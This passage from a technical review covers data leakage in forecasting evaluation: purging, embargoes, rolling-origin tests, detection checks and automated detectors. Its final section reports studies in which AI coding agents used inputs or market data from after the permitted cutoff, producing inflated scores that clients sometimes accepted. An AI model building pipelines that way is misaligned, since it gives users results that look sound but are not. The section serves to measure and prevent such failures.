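Real panels also drift, which this simulation leaves out. Suppose a factor common to all shops, such as the price level, follows a random walk with steps of variance s², and a model must predict a test block of n periods from its start. With earlier data only, the variance of the factor j periods into the block is js², which averages (n + 1)s²/2. If the model has also trained on data from after the block and receives the date as an input, it can interpolate between the data on either side, and the average falls to (n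 + 2)s²/6. For a block of 12 months, that is 2.3s² instead of 6.5s². Removing a few days of training data after the block would hardly change this, and *The Impossible Trinity* acknowledges that a gap cannot make up for drift.

### Rolling-origin evaluation

Rolling-origin evaluation, also called walk-forward validation or time-series cross-validation, keeps several test periods but trains only on the past. For the shop panel, with forecasts for the next seven days, it works like this:

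1. Choose a first cutoff that leaves enough history, say 31 December 2024.
2. Fit the scalers, the imputers and the model on windows from all shops whose targets lie before the cutoff.
3. Make forecasts throughout the next quarter and record the errors.
4. Move the cutoff forward by a quarter, which adds the quarter just tested to the training data, and repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. Report the error for each quarter as well as the average.

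The training period can either expand or keep a fixed length, here three years:

| Cutoff | Expanding training period | Fixed-length training period | Test period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 Dec 2024 | Jan 2021 to Dec 2024 | Jan 2022 to Dec 2024 | Jan to Mar 2025 |
| 31 Mar 2025 | Jan 2021 to Mar 2025 | Apr 2022 to Mar 2025 | Apr to Jun 2025 |
| 30 Jun 2025 | Jan 2021 to Jun 2025 | Jul 2022 to Jun 2025 | Jul to Sep 2025 |
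| 30 Sep 2025 | Jan 2021 to Sep 2025 | Oct 2022 to Sep 2025 | Oct to Dec 2025 |

An expanding training period suits short series because it discards nothing. A fixed-length period drops the oldest data, which helps if old patterns no longer hold. The choice sometimes matters little. *The Surprising Robustness of Partial Least Squares* (2024) reports that an expanding period did not give smaller forecast errors than a fixed one in its application. Hewamalage and colleagues suggest starting with an expanding period when series are short and switching to a fixed length later.

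Within a test quarter, the model can receive each new day's sales as inputs without being refitted. Hewamalage and colleagues call this updating, as opposed to recalibrating, which refits the model. They say updating is more common with machine-learning models, which are usually retrained only occasionally. Neither practice leaks data in itself. However, the researchers warn that because test data regularly moves into training, a coding error can easily leak it too early, and outsiders will have trouble noticing.

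In a panel, each split must use the same dates for every entity. Cerqua and colleagues point out that TimeSeriesSplit, a function in the Python library scikit-learn, suits single series but not panels. It splits rows by their position in the table. If the table from the opening example lists shop A's eight days and then shop B's, the second of three splits trains on all of shop A, up to 8 May, and tests on shop B from 1 to 4 May. Cerqua and colleagues knew of only two packages made for panels, one for R and one for Python. Without such a package, a builder can split the list of dates and then select all the shops' rows for each set of dates.

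**Limits of keeping time order.** Suppose a share p of the data comes before the earliest test row. The model tested on that row can train on at most p, and the test periods can cover at most 1 − p. *The Impossible Trinity* states this limit as α + β ≤ 1, where α is the share of the data in the smallest training set and β is the share that the tests cover. The expanding scheme in the table reaches the limit, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. Five-fold cross-validation has α = 0.8 and β = 1, which is possible only because it trains on later data.

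The models in the early tests also train on less data than the final model will. Their errors therefore tend to be too high, and comparisons favour simple models, which need less data. A panel reduces the problem because a thousand shops supply many rows within a single year, but those rows still cover only one Christmas.

Test periods may overlap as well. *The GT-Score* (Sheppert, 2026), a study of trading strategies, trained on four years, validated on the next two and moved forward one year at a time, giving nine splits per asset. Most years fall in two validation periods, so the nine scores are not independent.

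### Purging and the embargo

With a single cutoff, purging removes the h − 1 windows before the test period whose targets overlap the test targets. A test block in the middle of the data has training windows on both sides, so both sides need purging. *The 10 Reasons Most Machine Learning Funds Fail* (López de Prado, 2017) described this two-sided purge for financial data and added an embargo, which removes the training rows right after the test block.

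The embargo is needed because financial inputs change slowly. The inputs just after a test block resemble those at its end, so a model trained on those later rows can learn what happened in the block. López de Prado sees no need for an embargo before the block, because a forecaster would already have that data. He thinks an embargo of about 1% of the series length is often enough.

For the shop panel, suppose 2023 is the test block, the model reads 28 days of sales, and the targets are the next seven days. The series has 1,826 days, so 1% is about 18 days. For each shop, the training set changes as follows:

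| Forecast origins | Windows | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 25 to 30 Dec 2022 | 6 | purged, because their last targets fall in 2023 |
| 25 to 30 Dec 2023 | 6 | purged, because their first targets fall in 2023 |
| 31 Dec 2023 to 17 Jan 2024 | 18 | removed by the 1% embargo |
| 18 to 27 Jan 2024 | 10 | kept, although their inputs include sales from 2023 |

An embargo of 28 days, the length of the input window, would also remove the last group. Those windows use test values only as training inputs, which leaks less than using them as targets, but there are only ten of them per shop to lose.

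*Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* (2022) removes five days on each side of every test block. Sheppert leaves 30 days between training and validation and calls the gap an embargo, but it functions as a purge because it comes before the validation period. Neither a single cutoff nor a rolling-origin test needs an embargo.

If the test set consists of several separate blocks, the same removals apply around each. López de Prado's combinatorial purged cross-validation uses such test sets, dividing the series into N groups and testing on every choice of k of them. With N = 6 and k = 2 there are 15 splits, and each group is tested five times, so the forecasts can be combined into five complete histories, each with its own score. *Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* (2024) used ten groups with eight for testing, which gave 45 splits and 36 histories, but each model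 trained on only two groups.

López de Prado prefers this method to walk-forward testing, which tests a single history and makes its early decisions on little data. He also argues that if training on the past were the stricter test, strategies should look better when researchers run the data backwards, but they don't consistently. This is a fair warning that researchers can overfit a walk-forward test too, but it doesn't show that training on later data is harmless, because a backward test also follows time order, only in reverse.

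According to *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025), a 2024 comparison found that combinatorial purged cross-validation was the best method for limiting overfitting, though walk-forward testing remains the industry standard for realistic simulation. The noise experiment in *The Impossible Trinity* doesn't show that purging helps, because unshuffled folds scored about zero even without purging, and purged folds scored 0.000.

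Purging also removes a larger share of the training data when series are short. *The Impossible Trinity* advises keeping k(2H + e)/T far below 1, where k is the number of folds, H the length of the target period, e the embargo and T the length of the series. With five folds, this ratio is 5 × (14 + 18)/1,826, or 0.09, for the shops. For a patient with 100 hourly readings, a five-hour target period and a ten-hour embargo, it is 1.

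### When ordinary cross-validation is valid

Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) showed in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series prediction* that ordinary k-fold cross-validation, even with shuffled rows, works for purely autoregressive models if the models' errors are uncorrelated. These models predict a series only from its own past values.

Suppose each value is φ times the previous one plus an independent shock, and a regression estimates only φ from rows that pair yesterday's value with today's. Training on rows later than the test row then gives no unfair advantage, because the shock in the test row, which nobody can predict, is not part of the error in any training row. The next row does contain the test value, but only as an input, and the regression cannot use it to look up the answer.

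Hewamalage and colleagues set out what this requires:

- The inputs are past values of the same series, with no outside variables.
- The model has enough lags to capture the pattern. A Ljung–Box test, which checks a series for correlation with its own past, can show whether the out-of-sample errors still contain any.
- The series is stationary, meaning that its distribution does not change over time, or becomes so after a step such as differencing.
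- The model does not carry a state from row to row. Exponential smoothing and recurrent networks run through a series in order and cannot easily skip the held-out values.

If the model has too few lags, neighbouring errors are correlated and cross-validation understates the true error. *lassopack* (2019), a package for the statistics program Stata, notes that too many lags are less of a problem and recommends cross-validation for such models. For correlated errors, *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) suggests testing on one observation at a time and leaving a gap on both sides. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, instead give a criterion for when ordinary cross-validation is suitable and a correction for when it isn't.

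Most panel benchmarks don't meet these conditions. Many use outside variables such as prices or holidays. Overlapping targets create correlated errors even when the model is right. In the noise experiment, for example, two 20-step sums that start d steps apart have a correlation of (20 − d)/20. Common shocks also make different shops' errors on the same day correlated, so random folds of shop-days leak even if each shop's own errors are independent over time. Holding out the same dates for every shop fixes only the last of these problems.

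Hewamalage and colleagues recommend k-fold with these checks for short series and rolling-origin evaluation for all others. They also discuss a 2020 comparison by Cerqueira and colleagues, in which unshuffled blocks worked best on stationary series and time-ordered tests on non-stationary ones. They caution that the models in that comparison had no means of handling non-stationary data, so its findings on such data may reflect the models as much as the tests.

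### The LSTM study of temperature data

The temperature study by Albelali and Ahmed, which found little difference between cutting windows before and after an 80/20 split, also covers cross-validation. On the same 1,462 days, from January 2013 to April 2017, they tried a 70/10/20 split with a validation period and ten unshuffled folds. The last three columns give the reduction in error from cutting the windows first:

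| Input days | Days ahead | Ten-fold RMSE, windows first | Ten-fold RMSE, split first | Reduction, ten-fold | 80/20 | 70/10/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.6476 | 1.7308 | 4.8% | 0.2% | 4.6% |
| 7 | 1 | 1.6347 | 1.7607 | 7.2% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8646 | 1.9359 | 3.7% | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 2 | 1.6841 | 2.0868 | 19.3% | −2.5% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 3 | 2.2987 | 2.8925 | 20.5% | 2.6% | 5.0% |

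Cutting the windows before splitting the data lowered the error of ten-fold cross-validation by up to 20.5%, and that of a single split by at most 5%. Albelali and Ahmed conclude that ten-fold cross-validation is the most vulnerable to leakage of the three validation methods. This is plausible because most folds have two edges where windows can overlap.

Overlapping targets can't account for most of the 20.5%. A fold has about 146 days, and at three days ahead, at most two target days at each end could also have been training targets. Even if the model had predicted all four perfectly, the RMSE would have fallen by only about 1.4%, assuming those days were as hard to predict as the others. Other differences between the two versions must matter more. For example, splitting first drops roughly the first ten days of every test fold. If the code also treated the nine remaining folds as one continuous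 series, some training windows would span the gap left by the test fold.

Random variation may also be part of the explanation. For forecasts two days ahead, the split-first version had a standard deviation of 0.47 across runs, larger than the 0.40 gap between the two versions. The windows-first version also had a lower error two days ahead than one day ahead, which is hard to attribute to anything the model learned about the weather.

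The "clean" ten-fold version also leaks. It cuts windows inside each part, but in nine of its ten tests the model still trains on later folds. Both designs in the comparison therefore train on the future, and 2.8925 does not estimate the error in real use. It also can't be compared with the 2.0325 from the clean 80/20 split, because the ten folds test all four years and the single split tests only about the last ten months. Running a rolling-origin test with and without purging would isolate the effect of the overlap. Because the study uses one series and one type of model, it also doesn't show how large the effect would be in a panel.

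### Leakage through choosing

A model can also learn from test data through its builder's choices. The simplest case is early stopping, which ends a neural network's training when the error on held-out data stops improving. If the held-out data is the test period, the number of epochs (passes over the training data) is fitted to the test data. Albelali and Ahmed used early stopping in all three designs, but only the 70/10/20 split, as they describe it, sets aside a validation period. In the other two, early stopping may have used the test data, which would make both versions look more accurate than they are.

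Hyperparameter search, which tries many settings such as the learning rate or the window length, has the same effect on a larger scale. Suppose 100 configurations all have a true RMSE of 10, and chance moves each test score by a standard deviation of 0.3. If the scores were independent, the best of the 100 would be about 2.5 standard deviations better than the average, according to an approximation López de Prado gives. Its RMSE would be about 9.25, which is 7.5% better purely by chance.

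In practice the scores are correlated, because all the configurations are tested on the same days. With a correlation of r, the part of the variation that differs between configurations has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √(1 − r). If r = 0.9, that is 0.095, and the lucky gain falls to about 2.4%, which is still as large as the gap between models in many published comparisons. A short test period increases the lucky gain by adding to the chance variation.

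Keeping time order doesn't stop repeated attempts from producing a good result by chance. López de Prado notes that at the usual 5% significance level, it takes about 20 attempts to find a strategy that looks good by chance, even in a walk-forward test. Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, likewise found that searching over model specifications produces statistically significant backtests on data where nothing is predictable. Attempts include both automated searches and a researcher checking the test score, adjusting the model and trying again. Publishing the number of configurations and test runs lets readers judge how much of a small gain could be luck.

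Leaks in the validation data distort the choice of settings. Cerqua and colleagues explain that random k-fold cross-validation, which most user-friendly packages run automatically, chooses settings for filling gaps between known years instead of for forecasting. *The Impossible Trinity* adds that the search will favour whichever configuration benefits most from the leak. If the final test period stays out of the search, its score is still valid, but for a model with badly chosen settings. Someone could then reject a method that would have done well with better tuning.

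### Placing the validation period

The validation period belongs between the training data and the test period, with a purge at both boundaries. In a rolling-origin test, the choice of settings should move forward together with the cutoff. For the last two quarters of the shop panel, the schedule is:

| Test period | Train candidates on data through | Choose settings on | Refit on data through |
|---|---|---|---|
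| Jul to Sep 2025 | 31 Mar 2025 | Apr to Jun 2025 | 30 Jun 2025 |
| Oct to Dec 2025 | 30 Jun 2025 | Jul to Sep 2025 | 30 Sep 2025 |

The third quarter serves first as a test period and then as a validation period. This is legitimate because a real forecaster would know those sales by October. It is no longer legitimate if the researcher redesigns the model after seeing the third-quarter test score and then reruns that test as well.

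After choosing the settings, the builder should usually refit the model on the training and validation data together, since the most recent months are often the most useful. If the validation run used early stopping, no held-out data remains to determine when to stop the refit, so the builder can reuse the number of epochs from that run. The builder can also keep the validated model, which has not trained on the latest quarter.

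A single validation quarter may favour settings that suit only that season. Using several validation periods from the previous year reduces this risk but multiplies the number of fits. Hewamalage and colleagues prefer a validation period at the end of the training data when a series is changing gradually, because the latest data is most like the future. The inner search may also use purged k-fold cross-validation, as *The Impossible Trinity* recommends for stationary data, provided all folds precede the test period.

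Validation data should match what the benchmark tests, in entities as well as dates. If the benchmark tests forecasts for new shops, tuning has to hold out whole shops too. Otherwise it may select a model that does well by memorising individual shops. Cerqua and colleagues point to a method by Babii and colleagues (2023) that samples whole units for cross-validation while preserving time order.

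## Checking a pipeline and measuring what leakage did to the score

Most of these leaks can't be detected from a paper's text, so a reviewer needs the code and the raw data. The checks below start with the model's inputs and end with its score, because an input check can lead straight to the faulty line of code, while a suspicious score only shows that something needs explaining.

### Change the later values

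A researcher can check a pipeline for leakage by replacing every value that became available after a chosen forecast origin, rerunning all the preprocessing from the raw data, and comparing the model's inputs at that origin with the originals. Any input that changes depends on future values. For example, with the origin on 3 May, the day of shop B's gap, changing the 4 May sales from 55 to 1,000 raises the backward-filled value from 55 to 1,000 and the linearly interpolated value from 52 to 524.5. The forward-filled value stays at 49.

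The comparison has to cover every input the model receives, regardless of the dates on their rows. temporalcv's *Common Pitfalls and Best Practices*, the guide to a Python package for time-series validation, warns about rolling averages that include the current day. If the row for 5 May holds the average of sales up to and including 5 May, and the model uses it to predict sales on 5 May, the forecast origin is 4 May. The reviewer then has to change the 5 May value too, and the average changes, which reveals the leak.

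Frozen scaling constants need an exception. They are computed from the whole training period, so they will change at every training origin, but this does not inflate the test score. The reviewer can hold them fixed at training origins. At test origins, no input should change.

Replacing the later values with large random numbers exposes a scaler fitted on the full series, but shuffling them among themselves does not, because their mean, minimum and maximum stay the same. Deleting some later values also helps, because gaps affect fills and filters.

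Rerunning a pipeline with later values replaced can miss leaks if it is done at only a few origins. Fonseca tried this kind of test on 33 pipelines with leaks designed to evade it, and it missed 18. The miss rate on ordinary pipelines is probably lower. Some of the missed leaks affected only origins between the tested ones. In other cases the output did not change because a later value and its replacement fell on the same side of a threshold, or because the code had given a later value an earlier timestamp. If a leak affects 5% of origins, a test at 20 random origins has a 36% chance of missing it, and a test at 90 has a 1% chance. Testing origins inside gaps, at the start of a series and just before the cutoff finds most fill errors faster.

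The test also depends on the recorded times being correct. If a diagnosis code carries the admission date but was assigned later, the reviewer will not change it when testing an origin during the stay, so the test will miss the leak. The test also doesn't show which windows are in the training set.

### Rebuild the training set from truncated data

The next check is to delete everything after the cutoff from the raw files, rebuild the training set, and compare it with the original. The two should have the same values, features and entities. This comparison catches scalers, decompositions and feature selection that used the full series. It also catches a less familiar case from the temporalcv guide, a flag for volatile days whose threshold is the 90th percentile of the whole series. A missing or extra entity suggests a filter that used data from the test period, like the apparent rule for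 inactive bank customers in the recommender benchmark.

Truncation needs no replacement values, and it finds transforms whose output depends on the length of the series. If an imputer draws random numbers, both builds need the same seed.

Rebuilding at the cutoff misses any leak that happens entirely before the cutoff. Shop B's backward fill passes this check because 3 May and 4 May both precede the 6 May cutoff. Rebuilding also doesn't check the test inputs, so it helps to truncate the files at several test origins too and compare the inputs for each.

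### Count what training and test share

You can check for overlap by listing every training target and every test target as a pair of entity and date, then counting the pairs that appear in both lists. In the example with 100 steps, 10 of the 90 scored values are in both lists without the purge, and none are after it.

A second count should include every training target that became available after the first test origin, regardless of entity. This finds the leak between entities A and B, even though their training and test pairs never coincide.

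The same data can appear under different entity names, as in *IMU-Bench*, where two participants had identical files. Hashing each block of values without its entity label finds exact copies, and rounding the values first finds some near copies. Hashing will not find two different series that move together, such as the Dow Jones and the S&P 500.

### Compare with a persistence forecast

One way to check for leakage is to score the persistence forecast twice against the same measured targets, once using the pipeline's prepared inputs and once using the last raw value available at each origin. If the prepared inputs give a much lower error, as the backward fill did for shop B, they probably contain later values. A small gain isn't enough to show a leak without checking the code, because a trailing average can legitimately beat the last raw value on a noisy series.

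The next step is to divide the model's error by that of the raw persistence forecast. An MAE of 1.2 for the model and 1.5 for persistence gives a ratio of 0.8. No particular ratio proves a leak. A ratio of 0.1 would be hard to believe for tomorrow's share price. For hourly electricity demand a day ahead, it might only mean that persistence is a poor baseline and that repeating the same hour of the previous day would be a fairer one. In either case, a leak that lowers the error by a few per cent will not stand out.

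Random data can expose leakage because the correct score is known in advance. Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022), in *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, generated 200 rows of random numbers with 10,000 features and random yes-or-no outcomes. Selecting the 25 best features before splitting the data gave a test accuracy of 0.76, although no model could exceed 0.5 except by chance. For a panel, a reviewer can replace the series with independent random draws, keep the gaps where they were, and run the whole pipeline. Any skill then comes from a leak or from chance, and repeating the test a few times can distinguish the two.

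Shuffling only the training targets is a weaker test. temporalcv offers a gate that halts when a model beats versions of itself trained on shuffled targets. According to the guide, a halt means only that the model has found some signal, which may be legitimate. Any model good enough to use should therefore trigger the gate.

### Move to stricter splits

Training and test data can share more than rows and dates. To check whether this affects the score, the reviewer separates the two sets more strictly, keeps the model and features fixed, and compares the new score with the original.

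*Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, a November 2026 study by Pavel Gurov, follows 32.5 million lines of code in 120 software projects. An early model used lines written in one half-year, split by file, to predict which would disappear within 90 days, and reached an AUC of 0.92. Gurov did not believe the result, because nothing in the study's other models explained so high a score, and checked the pipeline.

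Every feature was known when a programmer wrote the line of code, and no line was in both sets, so changing later values or counting shared rows would have found no problem. Counting shared dates would have shown that both sets covered the same half-year, but not how much the overlap affected the score.

Gurov then compared splits using the ranking model described earlier. Its concordance was 0.83 when the data were split by file, about 0.75 when split by commit, and 0.72 when split forward in time. The estimate of the leak is the fall from 0.83 to 0.72, or 0.11, and leaves out the AUC of 0.92 because that came from a different model and measure. Since guessing gives 0.5, the leak accounted for a third of the model's apparent advantage over guessing. When Gurov compared lines only with others from the same project, the fall was from 0.71 to 0.61, about half of the advantage.

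An earlier draft of the study attributed the leakage to lines that programmers delete together, not lines added in one commit, and Gurov tested that explanation too. Keeping all lines from one deletion on the same side of the split lowered concordance only to 0.77, close to the 0.75 of the commit split. Of the lines from one commit that are later deleted, two thirds are deleted in a single commit, so the two explanations overlap more than the study's conclusion suggests.

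The forward test trains on older lines than the other tests, so part of the last drop, from 0.75 to 0.72, may come from changes in the projects over time rather than from leakage. The result also depends heavily on the cutoff date. Forward concordance ranged from 0.55 to 0.72 across five cutoffs, so reporting only the 0.72 would still give too favourable a picture.

A score can fall without any leakage because the stricter task is harder, as when a model is tested on new people. A steady score doesn't rule out leakage, since the diagnosis codes that Ramadan and colleagues studied leaked even when the data were split by date and patient.

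### Measuring the distortion

Once a reviewer has found a leak, the question is how much it changed the result. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, answered this for many kinds of leak by running each model twice on the same data, with the same folds and the same random seed, and changing one step. For a forecasting benchmark, the distortion is

(clean error − leaky error) / clean error,

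so 0.2 means that the leak made the error look 20% lower. The procedure for a panel is:

1. Fix the test targets. Both runs must predict the same measured values for the same entities and dates, and the scores must be in the original units.
2. Build two versions of the pipeline that differ only in the leaking step.
3. Train both on the same number of windows with the same settings.
4. Repeat with several seeds, pair the runs by seed, and report the average difference and its spread.
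5. Do this for every model in the benchmark, including the persistence forecast, and compare the rankings.

Suppose a benchmark used a backward fill, and the reviewer replaces it with a forward fill:

| Model | Leaky RMSE | Clean RMSE | Distortion | Rank, leaky | Rank, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 8.0 | 10.0 | 20% | 3 | 3 |
| Linear regression | 7.0 | 8.0 | 13% | 2 | 1 |
| Neural network | 6.0 | 8.5 | 29% | 1 | 2 |

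The persistence forecast learns nothing, so its 20% gain comes entirely from the test inputs. The neural network gained more, probably by learning to use the filled cells, and it loses first place without them. Averaging the distortion over the three models would hide this change in ranking, which is usually what benchmark readers care about.

In the S&P 500 experiment, the error was 190 with the leak and 217 without it, a distortion of 12% with a standard error of about 5 percentage points over ten seeds. A single pair of runs could have shown anything from a large gain from the leak to a loss.

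For look-ahead, a third run, testing the leaky model on clean inputs, is worth adding. It shows how wrong the published score is for that model, while retraining without the leak shows what a sound benchmark would have reported. In the earlier example of independent draws, the leaky benchmark's reported error was 9% below a clean model's, but the leaky model's error on clean inputs was 9% above the clean model's. The reported error was therefore 17% below the error users would see.

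#### What spoils the comparison

Errors depend on the test data as well as on the model. Suppose a model with no leak has an error of 4 in a quiet quarter and 9 in a turbulent one. If the "leaky" run tests the quiet quarter and the "clean" run tests the turbulent one, the formula gives a distortion of 56%. Albelali and Ahmed's LSTM gap of up to 20.5% has the same weakness, because splitting first dropped some test days from every fold, so the two runs weren't tested on the same days.

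For yes-or-no outcomes, the share of a classifier's warnings that are right depends on the share of positive cases in the test set. Suppose a classifier detects 80% of the positive cases and wrongly flags 10% of the negative ones. If 20% of the test cases are positive, 67% of its warnings are right, but if 5% are positive, only 30% are right. AUC does not depend on the share of positives in this way, but it still depends on which cases are in the test set. In the county experiment, for example, the random split mixed the 2009 recession with calmer years.

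A stricter procedure often leaves less training data, which by itself raises the error. This was one of the problems with the bearing study. In the 100-step example, the leaky version trains on windows 1 to 68 and the purged version on windows 1 to 64. Dropping windows 1 to 4 from the leaky version makes the sizes equal, although the leaky version still has slightly more recent data.

Roth points out that a baseline with random folds already benefits from leakage if its rows are related in time or by group, so the measured difference between it and the leaky run is too small. A reviewer should therefore put the baseline through the same checks as the leaky run.

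#### Typical sizes, and a measure that hides them

Roth ran these paired comparisons on up to 2,047 public tables with yes-or-no outcomes. Fitting scalers and similar steps on all the data changed the AUC by 0.005 or less on average. Picking the best of several models by their test scores raised it by 0.040, and reporting the best of ten random seeds by 0.045. Ignoring time order raised it by 0.023 on 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, but by almost nothing on datasets without real drift.

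These figures are a good guide to priorities for ordinary tables, and they suggest that many warnings about scalers concern trivial effects. They transfer poorly to panels because most of the tables have independent rows, where fitting a scaler on the test rows adds little information beyond what is in the training rows. In a panel with a trend, fitting the scaler this way can reveal the level of the test period.

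The choice of measure can make a leak look small. In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) predicted death in hospital on 430,731 admissions from MIMIC-IV, with and without inputs that become available only later in the stay. The leak raised the AUC by 0.07 and the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many of the model's warnings are right, by 0.38. Only 2% of the patients died, and with so few positive cases a model can rank most patients correctly and still give mostly false alarms. For rare outcomes, a comparison should report both measures.

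### Automated detectors

Yang and colleagues built a tool that analyzes the code of a data-science notebook without running it. It follows each dataset through the program and marks operations that combine several rows, such as taking a mean. If such an operation covers both training and test rows and its result reaches the training data, the tool reports a leak. It also reports training rows that reappear in the test set, and test sets that the code uses repeatedly to score models.

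In 100 notebooks that an author had labelled by hand, the tool found 40 of the 59 leaks and raised one false alarm. Labelling by hand was also hard, and the team had to correct its labels for seven notebooks. The tool flagged 29.6% of 107,603 public notebooks. Where preprocessing leaked, the faulty step was on average 293 lines from the training code, which helps explain why readers overlook it.

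The tool deliberately does not check for wrong splits of time-series data, which is a large gap for panels. It also treats the pandas function `fillna` as safe because it fills each row with a supplied value. In older versions of pandas, the same function can also fill backward from the next row, so a tool that checks only the function's name would miss backward filling, the most damaging kind of fill for panels. *LeakageDetector* (2025), a plugin for the PyCharm code editor, builds on this analysis.

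Fonseca takes the opposite approach with a checker that uses the time each value becomes available and accepts a pipeline only if it can prove that no decision depends on a later value. It rejected all 33 leaking pipelines, but also 15 of 20 clean ones. This is because it cannot tell, for example, that subtracting a future value from itself leaves no information about the future. Most of the clean pipelines were designed to trick the checker, so it should do better on ordinary code, but users first have to write their pipeline in the checker's notation. Fonseca also proves that no program can certify every possible pipeline if availability times can depend on the data values.

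Language models are a flexible alternative, and how well they do depends heavily on the instructions. Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, wrote 48 pairs of trading backtests that were identical except for one flaw. These are the results for code, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the auditor:

| Instructions | Flawed backtests detected | Clean backtests wrongly flagged |
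|---|---|---|
| Find any flaw | 35 of 48 | 45 of 48 |
| Choose from a list of eight flaws | 48 of 48 | 10 of 48 |
| The same, with a note that many backtests are clean | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

Without the list, the model found only one of six cases in which preprocessing had used the full sample. With the list and the note, GPT-4o mini still flagged 38 of the 48 clean backtests, so an auditor's hit rate can't be interpreted without its false-alarm rate. None of the four models tested was a leading one in 2026, and the flaws were planted one at a time, so the results are weak evidence of how well a strong model would audit a long, messy pipeline.

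Some tools try to prevent leaks instead of finding them. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (Roth, 2026) describes software that refuses to train on data that its own splitting function did not produce, and that returns an error if someone scores the same test set twice in a session. It has a separate function for splitting by time. It cannot stop a user from computing a leaky feature before the split or from splitting again in a new session, and Roth leaves open whether its users make fewer errors.

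### Reporting forms

Kapoor and Narayanan propose model info sheets, forms in which researchers justify the claims that a leakage-free evaluation depends on. To address the three classes of leakage that Kapoor and Narayanan identify, researchers explain how they kept training and test data apart, why each input is legitimate, and why the test set matches the scientific claim. For a panel, useful answers would include the cutoff for each entity, the fill rule, the period used to fit each constant, the window length, horizon and purge, and the number of configurations tried.

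In their civil-war study, Kapoor and Narayanan judged that such sheets would have exposed the leaks in every affected paper, although readers could not have found the leaks from the papers alone. This is plausible, since researchers would have had to answer a direct question about imputation. But Kapoor and Narayanan designed the sheets and judged them in hindsight, and they did not test whether researchers who had made the error would have described it correctly.

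There is reason to doubt that forms reliably catch leakage. Gurov found that the code-lifetime paper described one rule for lines that programmers had rewritten, while its data-loading code applied another to a fifth of the sample. Only comparing the code with the paper's definition revealed the mismatch, and an honestly completed form would have repeated the mistake. Roth adds that existing checklists did not keep results affected by leakage out of published reviews of whole fields. This failure doesn't show that forms are useless, because many authors never fill them in, but a form works best as a guide to what the reviewer should check in the code.

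Keeping the test data away from the modellers is a stronger safeguard. Yang and colleagues recommend that an outside evaluator hold it and run the finished model. Withholding only the outcomes is not enough. In two Kaggle competitions that released the test inputs this way, the tool flagged preprocessing leaks in about 56% of the notebooks. In a forecasting benchmark, later inputs also contain earlier targets, so the evaluator must release the test data one forecast origin at a time.

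### Do AI agents avoid these leaks?

AI agents now write many of these pipelines, and whether they leak can depend on their instructions. Bao and colleagues asked agents to build a model predicting, at admission, whether a patient would die in hospital. The available inputs included the length of the stay and the procedures performed, which are unknown at admission. In September 2026, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GPT-6 Astra each chose leaking inputs in 10 of 10 runs when told only to maximise the AUC. When the instructions added that the prediction is made at admission and may use nothing later, neither did in any of 10 runs. A Claude Fable 5.1 chat run did not leak under either instruction.

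The test without the rule is somewhat unfair, since an agent that does not know the forecast origin cannot know which inputs are too late. A simple search algorithm with the same goal chose the same inputs. The practical lesson is to state the forecast origin explicitly. With ten runs per condition, observing zero leaks is still compatible with a true leak rate of up to 31%. In an August batch, for which the full logs no longer exist, older models did break the explicit rule, DeepSeek in 9 of 10 runs and GPT-4o in 4 of 10.

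Checking where inputs came from worked better than checking their names. A list of forbidden names caught all ten cases of leakage, but none after Bao and colleagues gave the leaking columns harmless-sounding names. A program that traced each input to its source columns still caught all ten. However, it relies on the agent to declare those sources correctly, and it does not cover leaks in preprocessing.

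Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FINCosmos*, set a harder task. Coding agents had to find their own market data, write a trading strategy for a simulated client and backtest it, using nothing after a date the client mentioned. Each agent had 30 sessions:

| Agent and model | All data within the cutoff | No trade before its signal |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-6.1 Sol | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 21 |
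| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11 | 9 |
| Kimi Code, Kimi K3 | 9 | 10 |

In total, 55 of the 120 sessions kept to the cutoff and 63 avoided trading before the signal. The remaining sessions did not all leak, because a session also failed if the agent delivered nothing that could be checked, and 70% of the agents' turns ran into a five-minute limit. More worryingly, the agent had used data from after the cutoff or traded before its signal in 15 of the 35 sessions that the simulated client accepted. The tests compare dates, so a backward fill inside the permitted period would pass both.

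Earlier measurements of leakage are mixed. *ML2B* (2025) ran a static analysis on 2,520 programs written by language models and found a possible real leak in 4% of them. *SemPipes* (2026) reports leaks in several pipelines from the agents AIDE and CatDB, and notes that most benchmarks of such agents don't publish the final code, so nobody can tell how much leaks affect the scores. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) found none of its predefined leaks in the runs of one automated research system, The AI Scientist v2, but did find other unsound evaluation choices. *MLE-STAR* (2025) builds a check into the agent, in which a language model extracts the preprocessing code, looks for leakage and rewrites the code. This check would miss a leak outside the extracted code.

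None of these measurements isolates the effect of gap filling or window purging. Someone who has an agent build a panel benchmark should therefore state the origin, the fill rule and the purge in the instructions, then run the checks on the result.

### What no check on the pipeline can reveal

Inspecting the pipeline does not reveal every leak. If a data vendor removed shops that later closed, or replaced the first published figures with revised ones, the score can be too good even when every later step is correct. A reviewer can only ask how the vendor assembled the file. The code also does not show how many models the researcher tried and discarded. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their tool cannot detect whether earlier versions of a notebook had already used the test set.

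Leakage is hardest to detect in a pretrained model whose training data only the developer knows. The inputs can pass every check even if the model was trained on data from the test period. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (2026) audited 91 papers on trading with language models. It found that almost none of the papers whose test period might overlap the model's training data controlled for the possible overlap.

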